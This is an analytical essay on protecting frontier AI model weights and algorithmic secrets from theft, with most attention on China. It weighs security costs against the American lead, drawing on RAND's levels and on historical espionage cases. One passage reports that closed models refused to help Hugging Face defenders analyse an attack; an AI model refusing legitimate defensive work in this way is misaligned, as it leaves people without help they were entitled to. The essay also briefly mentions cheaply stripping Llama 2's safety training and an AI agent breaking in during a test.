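RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and described a security level that would probably stop each class. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
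|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Up-to-date software, and logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying harder, and a programme to detect insiders |
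| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states, which can each mount more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the strongest states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

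The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Security starts to interfere with work at SL3. Some of RAND's experts said that access to the weights had to be cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. SL4 reduces productivity and convenience further, and may change how companies build data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

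The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. RAND's levels are based on opinions like these, not on measured success rates.

The most pessimistic experts support the claim that protection is futile, but only against the few operations that a state prioritizes most. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, explained why in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said the best state hackers can compromise almost any target, but attacks are expensive enough that they have to choose. If someone notices them using a secret software flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and a replacement may cost the hackers millions of dollars.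 Ladish also expected the strongest states to target leading AI companies, so these companies cannot count on being overlooked.

### Where the laboratories stand

Ladish guessed that most laboratories were then between SL2 and SL3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an essay published by Situational Awareness that Google DeepMind rated itself 0 that year on a different scale, which ran from 0 to 4.

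Anthropic, a leading developer, has since given an unusually detailed account of its security. In May 2025 it activated protections called ASL-3, which include more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and certain computers run only approved software. Anthropic said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In a footnote to its announcement, which AI for Less Suffering reproduces, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, along with state attacks that use unfamiliar methods. ASL-3 is close to SL3 but falls short of it, because SL3 should also stop insiders.

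When Anthropic (2026) introduced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, it reported that it had implemented its ASL-3 protections on its own and at reasonable cost. It warned that stronger protections might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's assessment of SL5. By April, it had started research projects on ambitious new kinds of security, according to its policy updates.

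Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends roughly SL4 security for any developer whose AI could replace its researchers or the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors do not, because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it thinks it might fall behind if it made commitments that its rivals did not match. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it recommends for everyone, since anything less must be inadequate by its own account.

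Anthropic's reluctance supports premise 5, that developers will not protect themselves well enough unless the law requires it, but it is not evidence that SL4 would fail to prevent thefts.

Some people in the industry are preparing for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft written for a nonprofit task force that includes engineers from leading laboratories. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief as contributors, but this does not mean that either endorses the draft or that their companies will adopt it.

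The security of the other leading developers is harder to judge. Google took about 19 months to suspect Ding, and prosecutors say an engineer bugged a conference room at OpenAI, but one incident does not establish a company's general level of security. Anthropic's published controls are much stronger than the "swiss cheese" security that Andreessen described in 2024, but Anthropic does not claim they would keep out a determined state.

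### What partial protection achieves

Better security stops weaker attackers first. Lohn testified that most major past intrusions resulted from basic lapses, such as default passwords and unencrypted data. A company can fix these without armed guards or a government takeover, and doing so also protects it from criminals and less capable states. People who claim that security is futile ignore this benefit because they consider only China's best hackers.

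Several imperfect defences can work well together. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of getting through each layer, and success at one does not help with the next. The chance of getting through all *n* layers is 0.7ⁿ, which is 49% for two layers, 24% for four and 6% for eight. If the attacker makes five separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97% against two layers, 75% against four and 26% against eight.

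These figures are illustrative, and real layers are rarely so independent, since one employee may have permission to pass several of them. Lohn also warned that an AI system could find the holes in a network's layers by probing it repeatedly, although he called the wider danger of AI-assisted Chinese hacking more hypothetical than real so far.

A large model is easier to protect because it takes longer to steal. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Under a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need about 32 days to send out a 2.8-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3, and the developer would have that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

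The same limit would do little to protect documents. At 3,000 characters a page, the 14,000 pages that prosecutors said Ding took would amount to about 42 megabytes of plain text, which could be sent out in less than a minute. A laboratory may therefore be able to guard its weights even if its ideas leak, and a rival with only the ideas would still have to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted RAND's five security levels to algorithmic secrets and suggested that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

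Delaying theft is valuable because secrets go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give their inventor an advantage for only weeks, and others for years. If competitors would take 12 months to discover a method themselves, and better security delays its theft by six months, the inventor keeps half the advantage it would have lost to an immediate theft.

Protection also makes theft more expensive, but this matters less against the strongest states. RAND explains that these states develop hacking tools once and reuse them many times, so one more operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

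### Insiders, departing staff and slow construction

The claim that protection is futile is strongest for ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit people and careless habits. An employee can give away an important method in a casual conversation or a conference talk, and network security cannot prevent this.

The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know all of any important method. At level 2, a company does this informally by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it keeps lists of who may know what and monitors how information flows between groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting ideas is harder than protecting weights but "not intractable", and that the first two levels would be a small burden.

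The highest level of security would include a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel and possibly living quarters on site. Researchers could not belong to more than one of the most secret groups, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the extra security would be worth it.

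Staff who change employers are an even harder problem, because a company cannot recover the knowledge they take with them. California, where many of the laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. But an engineer is more likely to remember the main idea of a method than all the code and failed experiments behind it, so companies can still protect some of those details after people leave.

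Security is also slow to build. According to Ladish, Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen full security team members by early 2024. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Thiergart and colleagues warn that secure buildings and new safety features in AI chips take years to prepare. If the defences are not ready when a company develops a model that a state would make its greatest effort to steal, the claim that protection is futile will be right about that model.

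For now, the claim is probably correct about top-priority operations by strong states and about simple ideas that many employees know. It is much less convincing about other attackers and about model weights. Premise 3 therefore holds for a large share of possible thefts, but not all.

### What employees' nationality can show

a16z's summary of Horowitz's talk argued that laboratories with so many Chinese employees could never keep secrets. This makes sense only with some assumptions that the summary leaves out. At least one of those employees must be willing to pass on secrets, or vulnerable to pressure to do so. That person must also have access to something valuable, and the laboratory must fail to prevent or notice the leak.

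The first assumption has some basis, because China has sometimes coerced researchers, and a government can more easily threaten someone whose family lives within its reach. But we can't infer the number of spies from the number of Chinese employees, and restricting access to information can limit what a spy learns. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and 30 people know a particular method. If the spy is equally likely to be anyone on the staff, there is a 1% chance that they know the method. A real spy would try to join the right team, so the true chance would be higher, but it would still depend on who has access.

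Neither Horowitz nor a16z proposed excluding Chinese nationals. But someone who accepts the inference and still wants secrecy might conclude that laboratories should stop employing them. In a company with 500 Chinese employees and one spy among them, this would punish 499 innocent people. It would also miss spies of other nationalities, and the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI is Saudi.

Such a policy could also help China. Lohn said American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped Beijing's recruitment drive, and he recommended making the United States more welcoming to foreigners. An engineer who loses a job in California because of a Chinese passport may go to work for a Chinese competitor, which would gain the engineer's knowledge without any spying.

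Limiting access and monitoring everyone in a sensitive job would be fairer and would catch more kinds of spy. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help, and the US government generally grants security clearances only to citizens. If laboratories adopted that system for their most sensitive work, they would shut out many of their foreign researchers, including loyal ones.

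### Aschenbrenner's opposite conclusion

Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen's "swiss cheese" passage and shares his low opinion of the laboratories' security. Both men think that protecting AI like a nuclear secret would require the government. Andreessen finds such protection absurd and infers that AI is not like the bomb. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become at least as important to military power as the bomb was, so he concludes that the laboratories must be locked down.

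He wants laboratories to start by adopting the habits of secretive private companies, such as quantitative trading firms. These firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour's conversation to destroy their advantage. He thinks AI laboratories could do the same for a new method, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know its important details. Later, as Chinese spying intensifies, the government would help with isolated data centres, security clearances and constant monitoring.

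Aschenbrenner replies to the futility claim that security "only" has to stay ahead of China's current effort. In 2024 he thought Beijing had not yet understood how important AI would become, and so was not yet trying its hardest. That gave laboratories time to improve their security, but his argument weakens as China's interest grows. He also nearly accepts the futility claim for private companies facing the most determined attack, passing on an unnamed expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of a future human-level AI if it made this its first priority.

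He predicted in 2024 that the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without public evidence of such a leak. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because a theft of ideas could easily stay hidden.

Aschenbrenner argues that even if security slowed American research, keeping 90% of the country's speed as an advantage would be better than keeping none of it. This exaggerates the benefit of security, since security would not prevent every theft and a theft would not erase every American advantage. A fairer comparison is between the months lost to slower research and the months lost to theft. A 10% slowdown would set research back 1.2 months a year. If a theft would erase four months of the American lead, security has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points to make up for the slowdown. If a theft would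 erase seven months, about the whole lead, 17 points is enough.

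## What stolen AI would be worth to China

Premise 4, that protection saves more of the lead than it gives up, depends on how many months a thief would gain. Nobody has measured this for AI. The gain probably differs between weights and methods, and between a spy agency that wants to use a model and a company that wants to build a better one.

### Reasons to expect a small gain

Stolen weights lose value quickly because both countries keep developing new models. If the American lead is seven months and China steals the best American model today, the lead falls to zero. But American developers keep improving their models, so the lead grows by a month each month until it is back to seven, when China's own models catch up with the stolen one. Averaged over a year, the theft shortens the lead by only about two months. A model stolen three months before its release would be worth more, because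 China would start with a gain of ten months and the average over the year would be about four.

China would also need chips to run the model. If an American model were as large as Kimi K3, one copy would fill the memory of 20 chips that hold 140 gigabytes each. An intelligence agency could study the model or use it for hacking with a few hundred such chips. Serving millions of customers would take far more, and China could not train its own models on those chips while they were serving customers. Export controls therefore reduce the value of stolen weights, and an investor who wants to sell China more chips would make theft more rewarding by doing so.

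China also would not learn from the file how to build the next model. The file does not contain what engineers remember about why they chose one design over another, what went wrong in training and how they fixed it.

Scott Alexander argued that safety rules might help the United States by making its laboratories more secure. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to him, agrees that security could be stronger, but argues that better security would slow China only if Chinese progress depended on espionage or stolen weights, which "definitely does not seem to be the case" now. It adds that weights are worth billions of dollars and that companies protect them accordingly.

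The essay gives no evidence for its claim about Chinese progress, although the claim fits the lack of any confirmed theft of model weights. Even if the claim is true today, China could make most of its progress by other means and still gain months from its first stolen model. The point about companies is weaker, because a company does not bear the whole loss from a theft.

### Reasons to expect a large gain

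A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because it also reduces the computing power needed for later models. On Alexander's logarithmic scale, ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, so a method that makes each chip *k* times as productive is worth log₁₀(*k*) times as much. Doubling efficiency would be worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. The 2.5-fold improvement that Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3 would be worth 4.8 to 9.6 months, but it came from several changes, and a spy might learn only some of them.

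This benefit lasts until the thief's own researchers would have found the method themselves. Those researchers can work on something else in the meantime, so part of the gain may be permanent.

A stolen model could also speed up Chinese research. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish pointed out that OpenAI planned at the time to use human-level AI for safety research, and that the same system could do research on making AI more capable. If a stolen model made Chinese research 20% faster for the seven months before China caught up with it, China would gain about 1.4 months of progress and keep that gain after the model became outdated. A better model might provide a much larger gain, but China would need chips to run every copy that works as a researcher and every experiment those copies propose.

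Finally, a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Ladish's group, Palisade Research, spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore offers little protection against someone who has the weights. Ladish also worried that anyone willing to steal a powerful model would be less careful with it than its developer. Both dangers would matter even if the theft left the American lead unchanged.

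In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a "fast follow" strategy in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, smuggled chips and stolen advances would keep its models one to two years behind instead of four to five. That implies a benefit of about three years, but he did not say how much of it would come from theft rather than smuggling. His account rests mostly on personal conversations, and his estimated gap of one to two years is longer than the six to eight months that testers have measured.

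### East German industrial espionage

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Glitz and Meyersson estimated what East Germany gained from spying on West German companies and universities between 1970 and 1989. They used a database of what informants sent home to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports that they analysed 151,627 pieces of information in 16 sectors of the economy.

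Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords attached to each item to match it to a sector. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information later narrowed their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. The main test in their 2017 working paper, which sets out the method at length, covers changes over three years and accounts for both countries' patents, the initial gap, and lasting differences between sectors.

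This correlation could mislead because, for example, the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson ran one test that relied on informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi could not easily move to another industry. Another test used the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs. Both gave larger effects than the main test. The researchers also checked 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's information, and found no clear sign that those countries had gained on West Germany in the same way.

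A study of East German espionage concluded that, without it, the country's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association put the benefit at roughly €10 billion a year. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed a sector's productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. The 13.3% estimate is less certain than it looks, because the study's 2017 version put it at only about 6%.

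Some of the more detailed results are also useful for thinking about AI:

- *A few items mattered most.* The Stasi graded many of the items it received, and only 2.8% of those got the top grade. These had by far the largest effect on productivity. The grades were a rough guide, however, since some of the lowest-graded material also seemed to help.
- *Advanced sectors gained most.* In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West Germany, the effect was about 12 times as large as in the quarter where it was furthest behind.
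- *Theft replaced research.* Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the whole programme failed because secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs.
- *The computer industry still fell behind.* It was the Stasi's main target, but by the 2017 estimates West German productivity in the sector went from 376% above East Germany's in 1972 to 416% above it in 1989. Without espionage the figure would have been 562%.

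China resembles East Germany in some ways. It faces an embargo on advanced chips, and its government can direct stolen information to companies. Chinese developers are also close to the frontier, and East Germany gained most from espionage in industries where it was too. East Germany's computer industry may be the best comparison, because the technology was changing quickly and espionage kept the gap from widening but didn't close it.

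But East Germany had few lawful ways to learn from the West, whereas Chinese developers can read American papers, download American models and hire people who have worked in American laboratories, so theft would add less to what they already know. Also, the 13.3% is the result of two decades of spying across a whole economy, so we can't use it to estimate how many months China would gain from one stolen model. It does suggest that theft can be worthwhile even when the gain is modest. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm said its yearly budget for operations was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, which is tiny compared with the estimated benefit.

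### Stolen fighter designs

The best evidence that theft gains little comes from weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy a rival's most advanced weapon. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years despite limited access to British technology. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and its hackers later took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters. China commissioned its fighter, the J-20, in 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, it was still inferior to the American F-22, which had been in service since 2005.

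China's savings were small too. Gilli and Gilli put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20%, although the prices they quote, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16 to 30%. China also spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing its own engine for combat aircraft, and in 2018 some J-20s still had Russian engines.

Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small fault in one can disable the whole aircraft. A country that steals the designs still needs factories, laboratories and test ranges to use them. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, learned by engineers through experience and never written down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so no single defector could explain the whole aircraft.

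Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The US Navy needed about ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, because the people who had made it in the 1980s had left and few records remained.

Ladish said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone, and that China stole many of the designs by first breaking into less secure suppliers, then built a similar-looking fighter. This is good evidence that China can steal a closely guarded design when many companies share it. But the $50 billion is what the United States spent, not what China gained, and a fighter that looks like the F-35 can perform very differently.

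The theft still had some value. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. Gilli and Gilli themselves argued in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve.

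The lesson from fighters doesn't apply well to model weights. Someone who steals a fighter's designs still has to build the fighter, while stolen weights are the model itself and can be run on chips that are already for sale. An intelligence agency may still need some of the developer's software to run the model well, but writing that software is much easier than building a jet engine.

It applies better to algorithmic secrets, because a written method may leave out the tricks that made it work. Even so, AI researchers can test a stolen idea on a small model in days, whereas aircraft engineers have to build and fly a plane to test one. Several Chinese developers already train models that are months behind the best American ones, so they are closer to "almost there" than China's engine makers were.

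### The Soviet atomic bomb

Horowitz cites the spies in the Manhattan Project as proof that secrecy fails. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, by some estimates, those spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians put the gain at one to two years.

American forecasts can make the Soviet gain from espionage look larger than it was. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes many other things forecasters had to judge, such as Soviet scientific talent and access to uranium. That gap of nearly four years reflects all of the agency's mistakes, not just its ignorance of espionage.

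According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), their spies had kept Soviet leaders well informed about the Manhattan Project, but the leaders felt no urgency to speed up their own work, even when the United States was about to test its first bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he passed on the stolen information by suggesting promising lines of research.

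After Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, Kurchatov followed the American route, helped by details that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had supplied. The Soviet Union still had to find and mine uranium, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the project. Chips might limit China today much as uranium limited the Soviet Union, since a government that steals a method can still need scarce materials to use it.

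A gain of one to two years would be longer than the entire American lead in AI. But the bomb was a single goal, and once the Soviet Union had built one, it could not lose the time its spies had saved. AI has no such endpoint at present. If it reaches one, perhaps by automating AI research, a theft shortly beforehand could matter as much as atomic spying did, or more. If progress stays gradual, the comparison with the bomb overstates what China would gain.

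### Theft and regulation in months of lead

The history suggests that a theft could be worth anything from almost nothing to more than the current lead. We can still compare theft with regulation by estimating how many months each would take off that lead.

Let *c* now be the fraction by which a security requirement slows American work, *d* the fall in the yearly chance of a theft, and *g* the months of lead that a theft would transfer to China. The requirement costs 12*c* months a year and saves *dg* on average, so it preserves more of the lead than it costs if

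*c* < *dg* ÷ 12

Suppose protection lowers the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points (*d* = 0.05) and a theft gives China four months of progress (*g* = 4). Protection then saves 0.2 months a year, or about six days, so it is worthwhile only if it slows American work by less than about 1.7%. If protection lowers the chance of theft by 30 points instead, the limit rises to 10%.

| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Months a theft transfers | Months saved a year | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
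|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 4 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 points | 7 | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| 30 points | 1 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 30 points | 4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 30 points | 7 | 2.1 | 17.5% |

All these inputs are illustrative. A stolen unreleased model, or a method that roughly doubles efficiency, could plausibly be worth four months, but an ordinary released model might be worth only two.

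If a safety law does nothing about security and slows American work by 2%, it shortens the American lead by 0.24 months a year, or about a week. A theft that gives China four months of progress shortens the lead by the same amount on average if it has a 6% chance of happening each year. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 6% should regard theft as a bigger threat to the lead than that law.

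Some accelerationists call theft easy. If they think China is almost certain to steal four months' worth of American AI this year, they should expect the US to lose about 17 times as much from theft as from the 2% law. They may still believe that protection is too expensive or would not work, but they cannot consistently treat the law as a disaster for the US lead and the theft as minor.

### Assumptions that reverse the answer

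Very strong security can fail this test. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take a third of a company's budget. If it also slowed research by a third, the company would lose four months of progress a year, as much as SL5 would save by preventing a theft worth four months that was otherwise certain to happen every year. But spending a third of the budget on security need not slow research by a third. On Alexander's logarithmic scale, a company that cut its computing by a third would fall behind by two to four months once, not every year.

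So Andreessen may be right that guarding AI like the Manhattan Project would lose more of the lead than it saved, but he would be wrong to extend this to all security. Suppose a basic measure slows work by 0.5% and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. With *g* = 4, it loses 0.06 months of the lead a year and saves 0.4. A further measure that also lowers the chance by ten points but slows work by 15% loses 1.8 months and saves only 0.4. It makes sense to adopt the first and reject the second, so each measure needs its own calculation.

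The slowdown may also be larger than a budget suggests. *Contra Scott* notes that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and argues that they slow the business by far more than 2.5%. The essay does not measure the effect, and it is about complying with safety rules. But security teams can also make engineers wait for permission, so anyone who accepts the argument against safety rules should apply it to security too.

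The loss from a slowdown grows each year it continues, while the gain from stolen weights fades. Suppose protection lowers the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points, and a theft of weights shortens the lead by an average of two months over the following year. Protection then makes the lead about 0.6 months longer on average, and this benefit does not grow. If protection also slows American work by 2%, the accumulated loss exceeds the benefit after about two and a half years. Protection looks much better if China would use each theft to make lasting progress in its own research.

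However, a slowdown may shorten the lead by less than 12*c* months, because Chinese developers who follow American work would slow down too. If they slow by half as much as the Americans, the lead shrinks by 6*c* months and every limit in the table doubles.

The value of *d* depends on who adopts the protection. When several companies have models of similar quality, a spy who finds one well guarded can try another. One company might therefore make itself much harder to rob and barely change the chance that China steals an equally good model. A requirement that covers every company would lower that chance more, which is an argument for a law rather than leaving the decision to each company.

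The calculation counts only effects on the lead. Among other things, it leaves out the burden of security on employees, the attacks that may be avoided by going a month without a stolen, unguarded model, and the accidents that safety rules may prevent.

It also treats every month as equally valuable. *Contra Scott* distinguishes between a world where AI remains a useful but ordinary technology, so that losing the race would leave America in roughly Europe's position, and one where AI becomes so powerful that the loss would be permanent. If AI remains ordinary, a few months matter little, whether China gains them through theft or regulation. If AI becomes that powerful, a single theft at the wrong moment could outweigh many years of small delays, and the average number of months saved would be a poor guide to how much protection is worth.

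## Open weights, distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Those calculations measure the lead in the most capable model. An accelerationist can reply that it matters more whose models the rest of the world builds on. This is the best defence of opposing regulation while giving little weight to theft:

1. The leading country in AI will be the one whose models companies and researchers everywhere build on.
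2. Models with open weights spread fastest, because anyone can download and adapt them.
3. Nobody needs to steal a model that its developer has published.
4. The government should therefore leave developers free to publish, and guarding secret weights is a minor concern.

a16z argued for the first two steps in April 2026, in a paper by Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of its policy staff. They expected the next phase of competition to depend on who supplies the best platform for building models, not only on who has the best model. They reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also cited research estimating that a switch from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70%. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 2026, a16z, Y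 Combinator and many other organisations likewise wrote that American leadership would be "judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI spread through every sector.

Step 4 does not follow. Step 3 is true only of published models, and the best American models are closed. A Chinese developer that stole one could use it to improve its own open models, and so gain in the contest a16z cares about most. The argument is a good reason for American companies to publish more models, but not to leave the weights of their closed models poorly guarded.

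### Whether openness improves security

Andreessen told Tyler Cowen in January 2024 that security is very hard without open source, which reflects the view that outsiders help find flaws in published code. Writing for a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault made the same case, quoting the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They also cited a Linux Foundation survey in which 78% of business users said that open source improves security, but the survey measures opinion, and the foundation exists to support open source.

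In the open letter, the signatories applied this reasoning to AI models. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. By signing, a16z acknowledged that someone could break into a closed developer's systems, a risk its policy papers leave out. But the signatories did not mention Chinese spies, and they recommended more openness rather than stronger security.

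The comparison with software fails when someone finds a flaw. A software company can release a fix, and most users will install it because they want it. The developer of an open model can also publish a safer version, but people who prefer the dangerous one can keep it. The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

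Their point about defenders has better support. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* recounts that the company used open models it could run itself, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having an open model at hand, but it is not evidence about espionage, because GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful if every closed laboratory had been impossible to steal from.

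### What publication gives a rival

Critics of open weights object that publishing a model gives China the same weights a thief would have to work to steal. If an American company published its best model on the day it finished training, every Chinese developer could download it that day.

a16z's reply is that people will build on open models whatever American companies do, so if those companies hold back, the world will build on Chinese ones. The objection and the reply can both be right, because they need not concern the same model. Suppose American AI is seven months ahead. Publishing today's best American model would give China seven months of progress, and publishing one that is four months old would give it three. Publishing a seven-month-old model would give China nothing better than it already has, but that model would match the best Chinese one and could compete with it for users.

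Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects favours open models, thinks it safest for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. This delay works only if nobody steals the closed models in the meantime. An American company that plans to publish a model needs to guard it until its release, so people who want open models to help America compete with China also have a reason to want good security.

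Publishing weights might also shorten the lead by reducing profits. This is why Dean Ball of OpenAI called open models "decelerationist". Lambert explained that cheap open models force closed developers to lower their prices, which leaves them less to spend on the next model and makes investors less willing to fund it. He agreed with Ball about the effect but welcomed it, because he thought cheaper models would spread through the economy faster and make power less concentrated. Someone who cares only about having the best model has more reason than Lambert to worry about this effect.

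### How far American companies rely on Chinese models

The figure people cite most often for American dependence on Chinese models is 80%, which is associated with Martin Casado, a partner at a16z. In April, a16z correctly described it as the share of developers already building with open-source tools who use Chinese models. People often misquote it as the share of all American startups. If 20 to 30% of startups build with open-source tools, then 16 to 24% of all startups use Chinese models, which is still a lot of companies.

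Some of those companies would find it hard to switch. Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI company Particle, said a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately", according to Herald Business. He gave no count, and he was lobbying against a ban. Larger companies such as Cursor use Chinese models too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) argued in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative* that Chinese developers were updating their open models about three times as often as American ones.

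These companies also depend on Beijing to keep the models open. Interconnects reported that Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a July 2026 speech. In October, however, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, and told companies to register exports of them while it considered the final rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing cannot take back weights that Americans have already downloaded, but it could stop developers from publishing new ones, so a16z is right to want American alternatives.

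### The events of July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own service, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The model performed almost as well as the best American ones and cost much less. So many people signed up that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

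According to Thorbecke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first Trump administration official to respond. He accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation and said that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell controlled technology without a licence.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made more specific claims on X. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the company had acquired servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its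 AI models". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the distillation a "heist".

That same Wednesday the Little Tech Association, a new group of startups and investors that includes Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It asked them not to cut off American developers from Chinese open models. The group argued that American leadership required both "world-class American-made open-weight models" and access to those already available elsewhere, Herald Business reported. It also wrote that a ban on downloads would not stop the models from spreading, and asked for targeted safeguards.

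The startups may have been opposing a ban that was never likely. Herald Business, citing Politico's unnamed sources, reported that senior officials had discussed Chinese models that Monday but had not seriously considered an outright ban. Still, the startups had reason to worry. Interconnects quoted an Axios report that the year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List, and that officials had drafted rules aimed at Chinese open models.

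*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* followed on 24 July. Nvidia published the first version, which had 25 signatories, including a16z, Y Combinator, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. According to Microsoft, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

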